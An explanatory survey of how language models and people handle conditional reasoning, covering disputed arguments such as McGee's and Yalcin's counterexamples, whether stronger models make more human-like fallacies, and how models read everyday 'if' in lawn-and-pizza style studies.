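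But in a logic question, we are supposed to take the premises as true, even if they are implausible. Evans says that participants in deduction experiments are normally told to do this and to accept only conclusions that necessarily follow. Assuming the conditional rules out the possibility that John has a cat, so it follows that he has no pet. The contest's crowd workers evidently read the question this way, since they agreed with the official answer 98.8% of the time, though they were free to look it up.

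This reply settles what the answer should be if the reader knows the question is a logic exercise. In the Prize prompt, the reader has to infer that from words such as "statements" and "conclusion". Even explicit instructions don't always make people put their doubts aside. Byrne's participants were told to assume the premises, and most of those who read about the library's opening hours still rejected MP and MT.

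Assuming the conditional also leaves affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA) at 1, although both are invalid. To see this, the reader has to set aside the knowledge that dogs are pets and that some pets are cats.

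## Which logic decides the right answer

The answer key for a reasoning test depends on what "if" means. Logic textbooks use the material conditional, which is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. According to Holliday and colleagues, philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally consider this a poor match for the everyday word. The rival accounts of "if" agree about modus tollens (MT) with plain sentences, but they disagree about other arguments. On those, a model can be marked wrong for using the everyday meaning of "if" when the answer key is based on the material conditional.

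### Where the material conditional goes wrong

Contraposition turns "if p, then q" into "if not q, then not p". This is valid for the material conditional, because both sentences are false only when p is true and q is false. But suppose the forecast is for light rain at most, and someone says, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard." It doesn't follow that if it's raining hard, it's not raining.

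Contraposition is easy to confuse with MT. To use MT here, we would have to learn that it is raining hard, and then we would give up the first premise. With contraposition, we only suppose that it is raining hard, so the first premise can be true while the conclusion is absurd.

Another argument, strengthening the antecedent, adds a condition to the "if" part. It goes from "If you strike the match, it will light" to "If you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light." This too is valid for the material conditional but looks plainly wrong.

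On the most popular alternative account, "if p, then q" means that q is true in all the relevant cases where p is true. In the relevant cases of striking a match, the match is normally dry, so the first sentence about the match can be true and the second false. MP and MT remain valid as long as the actual situation counts as relevant, because then q must be true if p is, so p can't be true if q is false.

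Theorists disagree about which cases are relevant. If the same cases stayed relevant throughout an argument, contraposition and strengthening would both be valid. The philosopher Hans Rott notes that the founders of conditional logic, Ernest Adams, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, considered both clearly invalid for everyday conditionals. A critic can reply that mentioning water changes which cases we are talking about.

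The material conditional also gives strange results when the antecedent is unlikely. Dorothy Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Sue has only a 10% chance of a job offer and, if she gets one, a 10% chance of declining it. Most of us would say that "If they offer Sue the job, she will decline" is 10% likely. But the material conditional is true whenever there is no offer, so its probability is

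$$P(\text{no offer}) + P(\text{offer and she declines}) = 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91$$

### The case for keeping it

The material conditional easily explains some inferences that almost everyone accepts. Suppose a bag contains two balls, x and y, and all we know is that at least one is red. We can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. Read as a material conditional, this conclusion is false only when neither ball is red, which we have ruled out. If "if" means something stronger, it is harder to explain why knowing only that at least one ball is red is enough to reach the conclusion.

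Grice argued that the odd cases are true but misleading. Someone who knows that John is in the pub might say, "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library." This is true on the material account, but it misleads because the speaker could have said where John is. Rieger, in *Defending a Simple Theory of Conditionals*, turns this idea into the rule that we should assert a conditional only if we know that the material version is true and don't know whether either of its parts is true.

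Edgington replies that the problem affects what we believe as well as what we say. A person who thinks John is in the pub can privately reject the conditional about the library, with nobody to mislead. A rule about assertion can't explain that, or why we think Sue is unlikely to decline an offer.

*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026) offers a more recent defense, which applies to general rules such as "If the barometer needle falls, then there will be a storm." This rule says that a storm comes whenever the needle falls, and it remains true on days when the needle is steady. But Gheorghiu considers it true because it holds in every situation our theory of the weather allows, not because the needle happens to be steady today. That is close to the "all relevant cases" account, so it gives us little reason to grade everyday arguments by truth table.

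### McGee's challenge to modus ponens

Even modus ponens (MP) is open to dispute when the consequent is itself a conditional. McGee (1985) used the 1980 US presidential election to show this in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*. Holliday and colleagues use a version in which only three basketball teams can win the championship. The Lakers are the favorites, the Warriors are second and the Celtics are far behind.

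1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. This is certain, because nobody else can win.
2. The Warriors won't win. This is likely, because the Lakers are ahead.
3. Therefore, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. This is unlikely, because the Warriors would probably win instead.

Suppose the chances of winning are 60% for the Lakers, 30% for the Warriors and 10% for the Celtics. These figures are invented.

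| Statement | Everyday "if" | Material conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First premise | 100% | 100% |
| Second premise | 70% | 70% |
| Conclusion | 10 of 40 = 25% | 70 of 100 = 70% |

In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Here the premises allow at most a 30% chance that the conclusion, "If the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will," is false, but on the everyday reading of "if" that chance is 75%. The material conditional keeps modus ponens valid, but only by making the conclusion 70% likely.

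McGee traces the problem to exportation, which lets us infer "if p, then if q, then r" from "if p and q, then r". He proved that, given some basic assumptions about logic, only the material conditional satisfies both exportation and unrestricted modus ponens. Anyone who rejects the material account therefore has to restrict one or the other. Keeping exportation can create another problem. Mandelkern shows in *If p then p* that a wide range of theories that treat those two forms as equivalent fail to make "if p, then p" a logical truth, unless they use the material conditional.

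One objection concerns the wording of the election example, whose second premise is "A Republican will win the election." Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, point out that "a Republican" could mean one particular candidate or any Republican. They argue that this ambiguity is one of two things that distort our judgment of the argument without affecting its validity. But the basketball version has no such phrase and seems just as bad, so the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

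### Yalcin's challenge to modus tollens

In *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, Yalcin (2012) describes an urn of 100 marbles. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup.

| | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big | 10 | 30 |
| Small | 50 | 10 |

1. If the marble is big, then it's likely red. This is right, because 30 of the 40 big marbles are red.
2. The marble is not likely red. This is also right, because only 40 of the 100 marbles are red.
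3. Therefore, the marble is not big. This doesn't follow, because 40 of the 100 marbles are big.

Holliday and colleagues give a similar example with "must". Fido is either inside or outside, and we don't know which. If he is not inside, he must be outside. But he might be inside, so it's not the case that he must be outside. By modus tollens, Fido is inside, which we haven't established.

Stojnić (2016), in *One's Modus Ponens*, objects that these arguments only look like MT, because a word changes its meaning between the premises. If someone says "If Jane is out, then she is having fun" and then, pointing at Mary, "She is not having fun", we can't conclude that Jane is in. This isn't a counterexample to MT, because "she" refers to a different person in each premise. Similarly, on this view, "likely" means likely among big marbles in the first marble premise and likely overall in the second.

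Yalcin agrees that the two premises concern different probabilities. But he argues that "likely" can mean the same thing in both, with the "if" clause changing which marbles it applies to. The dispute is about whether modus tollens has failed or the argument was never modus tollens. Either way, we shouldn't conclude that the marble is small. A tester who looks only at the pattern of words would mark the sensible answer, "No", as wrong.

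This matters for some results on newer models. In Wang and Shi's experiment, all of o1's modus tollens mistakes involved sentences with "must". Whether they were really mistakes depends on which part of the sentence "must" applies to.

The position of "probably" can also change the right answer. In the party argument that Hasan and colleagues tested, Ashwin goes if Savir does, so if Ashwin probably isn't going, Savir probably isn't either. This inference can fail if the conditional is only probably true. Suppose Savir goes to 60 parties out of 100, and Ashwin goes to 36 of those and no others. If Savir is at a party, Ashwin probably is too. Ashwin probably isn't at any given party, since he misses 64 of the 100, yet Savir probably is, since he goes to 60. Hasan and colleagues' formula for the argument includes this extra "probably", which would make the argument invalid, but their example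 question leaves it out, so their answer is right.

### How models of 2024 answered

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on settled and disputed arguments. They wrote one example of each pattern by hand and used language models to help write 19 more. They also made versions with nonsense words and, for arguments with two premises, versions with the premises in the opposite order.

The settled patterns included two valid forms, MP and MT, and two invalid ones, affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA). On these patterns, the best model scored 89.5% without writing out its reasoning. The lowest score was 45.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models generally did better, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

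| Llama 3.1 model | Answer only (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7 | 73.2 |
| 70 billion | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| 405 billion | 89.5 | 90.5 |

These scores combine many patterns, so they don't show that every model improved on MT in particular. But they are evidence against the idea that larger models of that period were generally worse at simple logic. Written reasoning helped the smallest model most.

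The wording of the question also affected the answers. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made little difference on AC. Asking "Is this form of argument logically valid?" made some models less likely to accept invalid arguments, but it also made some less likely to accept valid ones. On a test with only invalid arguments, this general caution could look like better reasoning.

Most models rejected contraposition and strengthening in examples like the rain and the match. Those answers would be wrong under a truth-table answer key, but Holliday and colleagues take them as evidence that models, like people, don't treat everyday "if" as the material conditional.

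However, the models that did best on the settled patterns all accepted McGee's argument when they answered without written reasoning. They did better with written reasoning, but most of the best models still accepted the argument surprisingly often. A model that used the material conditional would be right to accept it, but should then accept contraposition and strengthening too. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralized a rule that works for simple sentences by applying it to complicated ones.

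The results for "must" are harder to defend under any logic. Both of these arguments begin with "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been at the wedding" and conclude that Mary wasn't there:

- It's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding. Many models accepted this version.
- Sue might not have been at the wedding. Some of the same models rejected this version.

Those models also agreed that if Sue might not have been there, then it's not the case that she must have been. So by their own answers, the second premise of the rejected argument implies the second premise of the accepted one, and they should have accepted both arguments or rejected both. This inconsistency is a mistake whether Yalcin or Stojnić is right.

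The researchers found a similar inconsistency with "or" in place of "if". To test whether asking each question separately had caused it, they asked leading models the related questions in a single conversation. The answers were still often inconsistent, and they changed with the order of the questions.

### Reasoning models and the truth table

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models on ten argument patterns, with 20 questions for each. The models were nearly perfect on plain modus ponens and modus tollens. But they accepted almost every argument of the form "not p; therefore, if p, then q", which is valid for the material conditional but sounds wrong in conversation. In one example, the premise is that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 does equal 5, there is a blue car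 outside.

In a sample of its written reasoning, one of Alibaba's Qwen models used the textbook method. It was asked whether "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" follows from the fact that the tower is not in London. The model rewrote "if P, then Q" as "not P or Q" and answered yes.

Neither example separates the two accounts of "if" well. 2 + 2 cannot equal 5, so it is trivially true that there is a blue car in every possible case where it does. Socrates was born in Greece wherever the tower is. The form of argument is still invalid on the "all relevant cases" account, but an example with a possible antecedent and a false consequent would test it better. Ozeki and colleagues took their everyday answers from research in logic and linguistics, and acknowledge that they still need to compare the individual questions with people's judgments.

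They then told models which standard to use and scored them on the patterns where the two standards give different answers. The score is the share of answers that follow formal logic minus the share that follow everyday judgment, so it runs from +1 to −1. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, every model except Llama 3.3 scored close to +1. When it asked for everyday judgment, no model scored below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near zero. Instructions can therefore get most of these models to follow formal logic, but are less effective at getting them to follow everyday judgment.

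### Which answers are settled

The table shows how the answer key changes with the meaning of "if".

| Argument | Material conditional | Everyday "if" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MP and MT with plain sentences | Valid | Valid |
| AC and DA | Invalid | Invalid, unless "if" means "if and only if" |
| Contraposition and strengthening | Valid | Invalid on the leading accounts |
| Not p; therefore, if p, then q | Valid | Invalid on the leading accounts |
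| MP with a conditional as its consequent | Valid | Disputed |
| MT with "must" or "likely" in its consequent | Valid | Disputed |

The Inverse Scaling Prize's modus tollens questions belong in the first row. McGee sees no reason to doubt modus ponens for simple conditionals, and Yalcin accepts modus tollens in the marble example once the word "likely" is removed from the premises. We therefore can't defend the large models that answered "No" to the pet-and-dog question by saying that the test used the wrong logic.

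## Whether stronger models make more human-like mistakes

The large models that answered "No" to the Prize's modus tollens questions were wrong, and the contest's organisers thought they were copying a human mistake. If so, we might expect models' mistakes to look more human as the models improve. Some researchers have found this, mostly on problems designed to mislead people. But stronger models usually make fewer mistakes overall, and some of the best recent ones avoid errors that people often make.

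### Fewer mistakes, but a larger share of human ones

A model's error rate is the share of questions it gets wrong. Its error composition is the mix of kinds of mistakes among those wrong answers. The error rate can fall while one kind of mistake becomes a larger share of the errors. The table uses invented numbers for two models that answer the same 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
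| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Human-like wrong answers | 15 | 12 |
| Other wrong answers | 45 | 8 |
| Human-like share of wrong answers | 25% | 60% |

The stronger model makes slightly fewer human-like mistakes than the weaker one. Other mistakes fall much more, so the human-like share of all mistakes more than doubles.

If E is the error rate and s is the human-like share of errors, the rate of human-like mistakes across all questions is

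$$H = E \times s$$

H rises only if s grows by a larger factor than E shrinks. Here s grows by a factor of 2.4, but E shrinks by a factor of 3, so H falls from 15% to 12%.

### How one habit could produce good and bad reasoning

The erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by the philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues, is meant to predict which mistakes people will make. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". According to the theory, people treat new information as raising a question, and then try to answer that question as directly as they can.

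*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a card problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. The task is to decide whether it follows that Mary has an ace.

In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said yes. But John could have a queen, Bill a jack and Sally a king, with no ace in Mary's hand. The theory explains the mistake as follows:

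1. The first premise raises a question: is this the ace-and-king situation or the queen-and-jack situation? The reasoner holds both alternatives open.
2. The reasoner learns that Sally has a king. Only the first alternative mentions a king, so this looks like the answer to the question.
3. The reasoner drops the queen-and-jack alternative, although nothing has ruled it out.
4. Mary has an ace in the only alternative left, so the reasoner concludes that she has one.

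The reasoner could avoid the mistake by first asking whether someone might also have a king in the queen-and-jack alternative. This splits that alternative into one version with a king and one without. Sally's king then fits two alternatives, and Mary has an ace in only one of them.

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) applies the same steps to modus ponens. "If there is an ace, there is a king" raises the question of whether there is an ace and a king, or no ace. The reasoner then learns that there is an ace, which matches the first alternative, and concludes that there is a king. This time the reasoner is right to drop the second alternative, because it contradicts what they have learned. Asking further questions would not change the conclusion. Koralus proved that a conclusion is logically correct if no further question would change it.

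If the theory is right, a model could pick up human mistakes by learning from good reasoning, because the same habit produces both. The training text would not need many examples of the mistakes, as it would if models were copying them.

### Three generations of GPT

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this idea in 2023 on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 61 problems, mostly from Koralus's book on the theory. The problems included card problems like the one above, Wason's selection task, probability judgments and consumer choices. For each problem, they asked the models what follows and, in a second version, whether a particular conclusion follows.

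| Share of the 61 problems (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What follows?": correct | 56 | 48 | 64 |
| "What follows?": human-like fallacy | 18 | 33 | 34 |
| "Does this follow?": correct | 48 | 52 | 72 |
| "Does this follow?": human-like fallacy | 18 | 23 | 20 |

The percentages are shares of all the problems, not of the wrong answers. So when the models had to say what follows, the stronger ones committed human-like fallacies on more of the problems, with almost all of the increase between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Assuming no answer counted as both correct and fallacious, these fallacies also rose from about 41% of GPT-3's wrong answers to about 95% of GPT-4's.

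When the models only had to judge a conclusion, human-like fallacies barely increased, and the change was not statistically significant. GPT-4 drew significantly more fallacious conclusions itself than it accepted when asked to judge them. The Prize's modus tollens questions also asked models to judge a conclusion, so they differ from the questions that produced the clearest result here.

Three models from one company are also a small sample, and OpenAI has not published how they differ in size and training. The problems came from the theory's own examples, and some of the "human" answers were the theory's predictions rather than experimental results.

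Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also tried to prevent the fallacies by asking the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. For GPT-3.5, this prompt prevented 14 of 17 fallacies, while asking the model to reason step by step prevented 4. For GPT-4, it prevented 7 of 19, while the step-by-step prompt prevented 8. Because the special prompt had no advantage on the strongest model, these results only weakly support the theory.

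### A larger test with 38 models

Richardson, Koralus and colleagues tested 38 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their software started with simple arguments, including modus ponens and modus tollens, and altered them at random. It kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw a conclusion that does not follow. This produced 383 problems.

The software set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that the models could not rely on what they knew. Each problem asked what, if anything, follows. Another model translated the answers into logical notation, and programs checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises and whether the theory predicted it. The main measure was

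$$\text{fallacy rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The measure of capability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the correlation between compute and the fallacy rate was 0.49.

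But the correlation between models' ratings and their accuracy on these problems was almost exactly zero. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 91.7% and averaged 40.6%. Richardson and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the ratings and the share of all answers that were human-like fallacies. Their evidence is therefore about the mix of errors models make, and doesn't show that stronger models make human-like mistakes more often.

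Claude 3.7 Sonnet made one of these mistakes on a problem about astronomy. The first premise was that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, which is always true. The second was that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. The model concluded that moon 2 is visible, but asteroid B might be the only one that is. According to the theory, the first premise raises the question of whether moon 2 is visible, and the second seems to answer it because it mentions moon 2 being visible.

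The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, but it should affect a reasoner who treats one premise as a question and the next as its answer. People do respond differently when the order changes, and so did the models. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20% and 88% of fallacies, depending on the model, became correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some answers might have changed on a second try even without reordering, so these percentages probably overstate the effect of order.

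Richardson and colleagues chose only problems that contain a trap, so low accuracy on them is not evidence of poor reasoning in general. A model that reasons well on ordinary problems may go wrong here mostly by falling into the trap, so its errors could look more human than they would on a broader test. The results also don't show how well these models handle plain modus tollens.

Another problem is that accuracy on this test partly measures caution. A conclusion counts as correct if it follows from the premises, so a model can score well by repeating a premise or saying that nothing follows.

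The models might also have done better with more time to reason. The published prompts include an instruction to answer immediately, and the reasoning models could use only 2,400 tokens for thinking. Richardson and colleagues did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" here means that the theory predicts the answer.

The correlation doesn't show why the mix of errors changed, and Richardson and colleagues make no causal claim. They suggest that stronger models may have trained on more examples of flawed human reasoning, or that tuning on human feedback may have made models reason more alike.

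### Syllogisms that fool people and models

Larger models look better on problems that the researchers had not selected as traps. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and 139 people on syllogisms. These are arguments with two premises, each of which uses "all", "some", "no" or "some are not" to relate two groups. The study used base models and prompted them to think step by step.

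People were right about half the time on the 27 types of syllogism that have a valid conclusion. The two largest models did better, and the best reached about 75%. Accuracy generally rose with size, although the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest.

One syllogism has the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers (assuming there are some) are chemists and not artists. People gave this answer only 3% of the time. Every PaLM 2 model also did very badly, and accuracy sometimes fell as size increased, even though the larger models were better at syllogisms overall.

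Eisape and colleagues then looked for other cases in which people or models consistently chose the same wrong answer. They describe larger models as "somewhat more susceptible" to these fallacies. Across the 27 types, the larger models' pattern of confidence and accuracy was also more like people's.

But the larger models also solved some syllogisms that people find very hard. For example, if some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, then some artists are not chemists. People did little better than chance on this type, while the two largest models did much better. Training on human text evidently did not make them repeat every human mistake.

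The 75% figure leaves out the other 37 types, for which the right answer is that nothing follows. People are reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it. With these types included, even the best model would have been right only about a third of the time. The prompt made this problem especially severe by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call differences of this kind content effects, because the subject matter changes the answer while the logical form stays the same. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this pair of examples:

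- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments have the same form, which is invalid because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. People are much more likely to accept the first argument because its conclusion is easier to believe.

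Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. On easy questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models both did well, and content made little difference to accuracy. On syllogisms, both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. On Wason's selection task, several of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, as people did.

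The later journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, notes that larger models were generally more accurate but did not necessarily show weaker content effects. This can happen when accuracy improves by similar amounts on believable and unbelievable arguments, leaving the gap between them unchanged. On syllogisms, the medium-sized PaLM 2's answers depended mainly on whether the conclusion was believable, while the answers of larger versions also depended on the logic.

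Models and people can show similar content effects but make different mistakes. In Wason's task, people often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often than people did, and more often chose a card that can't break the rule because it doesn't match the rule's "if" part. This comparison is uncertain because another way of scoring the models sometimes made their errors look more like people's.

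### Models of 2025 and 2026

The best recent example of models making fewer errors but a more human-like mix of them comes from colored-grid puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two reasoning models on these puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles don't test deduction, but their wrong answers contain much more information than a "Yes" or "No".

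LeGris and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong answers by having a language model make small changes to a program that solves the puzzle. They kept the changed programs that gave exactly the same wrong answer, and found such programs for about half of the human errors they analyzed. The most common type of error was basing the rule on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver must color the least common shape red, but many people colored the rightmost shape, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

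The table shows how many puzzles the models solved and what share of their errors was of this type. The second column covers only errors that the programs reproduced, on 56 puzzles that people and models all sometimes got wrong.

| Model | Puzzles solved (%) | Errors based on the wrong feature (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 25.0 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0 | 49.1 |
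| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 63.7 |

The first three rows are the same model, so differences in training can't explain the change. From low to high effort, its error rate fell from 75% to about 28%, while the most common human mistake grew from 43% to 62% of its errors. If these shares applied to all its errors, the model would have made this mistake on about 32 of every 100 answers at low effort and 17 at high effort. As in the invented example, human-like mistakes became less frequent even though they made up a larger share of the errors.

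LeGris and colleagues also trained simple programs to tell human errors from model errors. The programs succeeded for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, but not reliably for the two setups that were more accurate than people. However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. On a wider set of puzzles, people also based the rule on the wrong feature in only about 45% of their errors, so the strongest models may have exceeded the human share of such errors instead of converging on it.

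*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) found a different result for everyday reasoning. The study gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about causes and effects. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time overall. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose results best matched theirs, was right 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, and they matched people less well because they avoided common human mistakes.

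This doesn't directly contradict Richardson and colleagues, who looked only at wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan measured whether the same questions were hard for people and models. A model that rarely errs can't closely match people's pattern of difficulty, even if its few errors are all ones people also make.

Newer models also do better on some traditional tests of reasoning. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 made the right decision on 99.6% of 256 syllogism problems in ordinary words, and the smaller GPT-5-nano on 97.7%. GPT-5 made the right decision and also explained it correctly on 93.4% of the problems, but GPT-5-nano did so on only 62.5%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic psychological tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the biased answers that earlier studies had reported. The paper warns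 that this doesn't necessarily mean the models reason better. Classic problems and their solutions are widely available, so a model may have learned the answers.

Other biases remain. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often judged syllogisms by whether the conclusion was believable, even when they reasoned step by step. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits existing beliefs, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, although switching on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which two reasoning models were better at resisting the way a question was framed, but not other biases.

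Training can also make a model's answers less human-like where people's judgments are arguably better. Ozeki and colleagues compared two of their reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base models. When asked to reason step by step, the ordinary models often matched everyday judgment more closely than the reasoning models did in cases where that judgment departs from textbook logic.

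## Literal and enriched readings in recent models

People usually read "if" as "if and only if" in a promise about mowing the lawn but not in an offer of pizza. Their reading changes with the sentence and the conversation. A model could instead read every conditional the same way, either literally or as "if and only if". Several recent studies compare models' readings with people's, and the stronger models are often no closer to people than the weaker ones.

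### Lawns and pizza in four languages

Morosi and colleagues gave 313 participants and 25 models short stories in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They tested the models in October and November 2025. In one story, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," and nobody has mowed the lawn. The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza.

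In both stories the antecedent is false, so on the literal reading Mary's remark leaves the consequent open and the answer to both questions is "cannot tell". Someone who perfects the lawn conditional answers "no", which is denying the antecedent (DA), and someone who thinks the pizza is there either way answers "yes". Morosi and colleagues marked these two answers as correct, so their accuracy score measures agreement with the enriched reading, and a perfectly literal reasoner would fail.

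People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time on lawn-type questions and 57% on pizza-type ones, with similar results in all four languages. Models did much worse on both, although they matched people on control questions in which the antecedent was true.

Morosi and colleagues sort most of the models into two groups. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table and seldom gave either expected answer. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, treated both types of conditional as "if and only if". The table compares some real results with the scores of three imaginary models that always give the same answer, assuming that "cannot tell" counts as wrong.

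| Expected answers (%) | Lawn type ("no") | Pizza type ("yes") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "cannot tell" | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 100 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 100 |
| People | 88 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 97 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 3 |
| Falcon 7B | 6 | 47 |

The sum of the two columns is a better measure of sensitivity to the type of conditional than the gap between them, because a model that always answers "no" has the largest gap possible. Anyone who gives the same answer to both types can match only one column at a time, so their two scores add up to at most 100%. People's scores add up to about 145%, which is possible only if they changed their answers to suit the type of conditional. Llama 3.3's scores add up to 114%, so it did this much less.

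Averages over many models can mislead in the same way. Morosi and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between the two types was about as large for models in general as for people. But suppose twelve models always answer "cannot tell" and eight always answer "no". Their average accuracy would be 40% on the lawn type and 0% on the pizza type, although none of them distinguishes between the types.

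### What happens to "cannot tell"

It isn't clear how the study scored a model that answered "cannot tell". Morosi and colleagues describe their procedures for people and models as consistent, but coders sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined before marking them, and used only true and false for the models.

How the coders scored "cannot tell" could change which group a model falls into. If they treated it as "false", a literal reader would score 100% on the lawn type and 0% on the pizza type, and would look like a model that reads "if" as "if and only if". If they marked it wrong, a literal reader would score 0% on both.

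Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that answers saying a story doesn't settle the matter were marked wrong. If Gemini had answered only "true" or "false", it would have said in 89% of the lawn-type stories that Paul got the money, though he hadn't earned it, and in 97% of the others that there was no pizza. Gemini much more likely said that most of the stories don't settle the matter. If so, its low score reflects a literal reading, and those answers were logically correct.

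"No" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that Mary's remark doesn't show that he did. A model using "no" in the second sense would answer "no" about the pizza too, as the eight models in the second group mostly did. To test which sense a model is using, we could tell it that Paul got the money and ask whether he mowed the lawn. A model that reads "if" as "if and only if" should answer "yes", while one that answers "no" whenever the conclusion isn't proven should not.

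Evcen and colleagues, who let people choose "Can't tell", also had a better test of whether a reading depends on context. They kept the conditional the same and changed only the question it answered. Morosi and colleagues changed the conditional itself, so a model could do well by recognizing familiar kinds of sentence. The lawn and pizza examples are standard in linguistics, and both probably appear in a model's training text.

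Morosi and colleagues also found no reliable difference between reasoning models, which averaged 64.8%, and ordinary ones, which averaged 63.8%. But these averages include the control questions, which outnumbered the critical ones two to one and which most models did well on. The study also lists GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model, although OpenAI released it as an ordinary one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training doesn't affect how models read "if".

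### Formal logic against everyday judgment

Ozeki and colleagues provide stronger evidence that reasoning training matters. They gave their questions to three ordinary models as well as the four reasoning models, and each model could answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". All seven models scored at least 99% on modus ponens (MP) and modus tollens (MT).

Formal logic and everyday judgment give opposite answers on six patterns. The table shows how often models gave the everyday answer. The ordinary models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

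| Argument | Formal logic | Everyday judgment | Reasoning models (%) | Ordinary models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not p; therefore, if p, then q. | Yes | No | 1 | 40 |
| You must tell the truth; therefore, you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 13 | 50 |
| You may have cake or fruit; therefore, you may have cake. | No | Yes | 36 | 80 |
| It might be raining or snowing; therefore, it might be raining. | No | Yes | 59 | 97 |
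| You may take the train; therefore, you may also not take it. | No | Yes | 16 | 38 |
| It might be raining; therefore, it might not be raining. | No | Yes | 3 | 42 |

The formal answers follow from treating "must" as "in every acceptable case" and "may" as "in at least one acceptable case". If you tell the truth in every acceptable case, then you tell the truth or lie in every acceptable case. If you have cake or fruit in at least one acceptable case, you might have only fruit in that case, so it doesn't follow that you have cake in any. In conversation, though, a host who says you may have cake or fruit means that you can choose either one.

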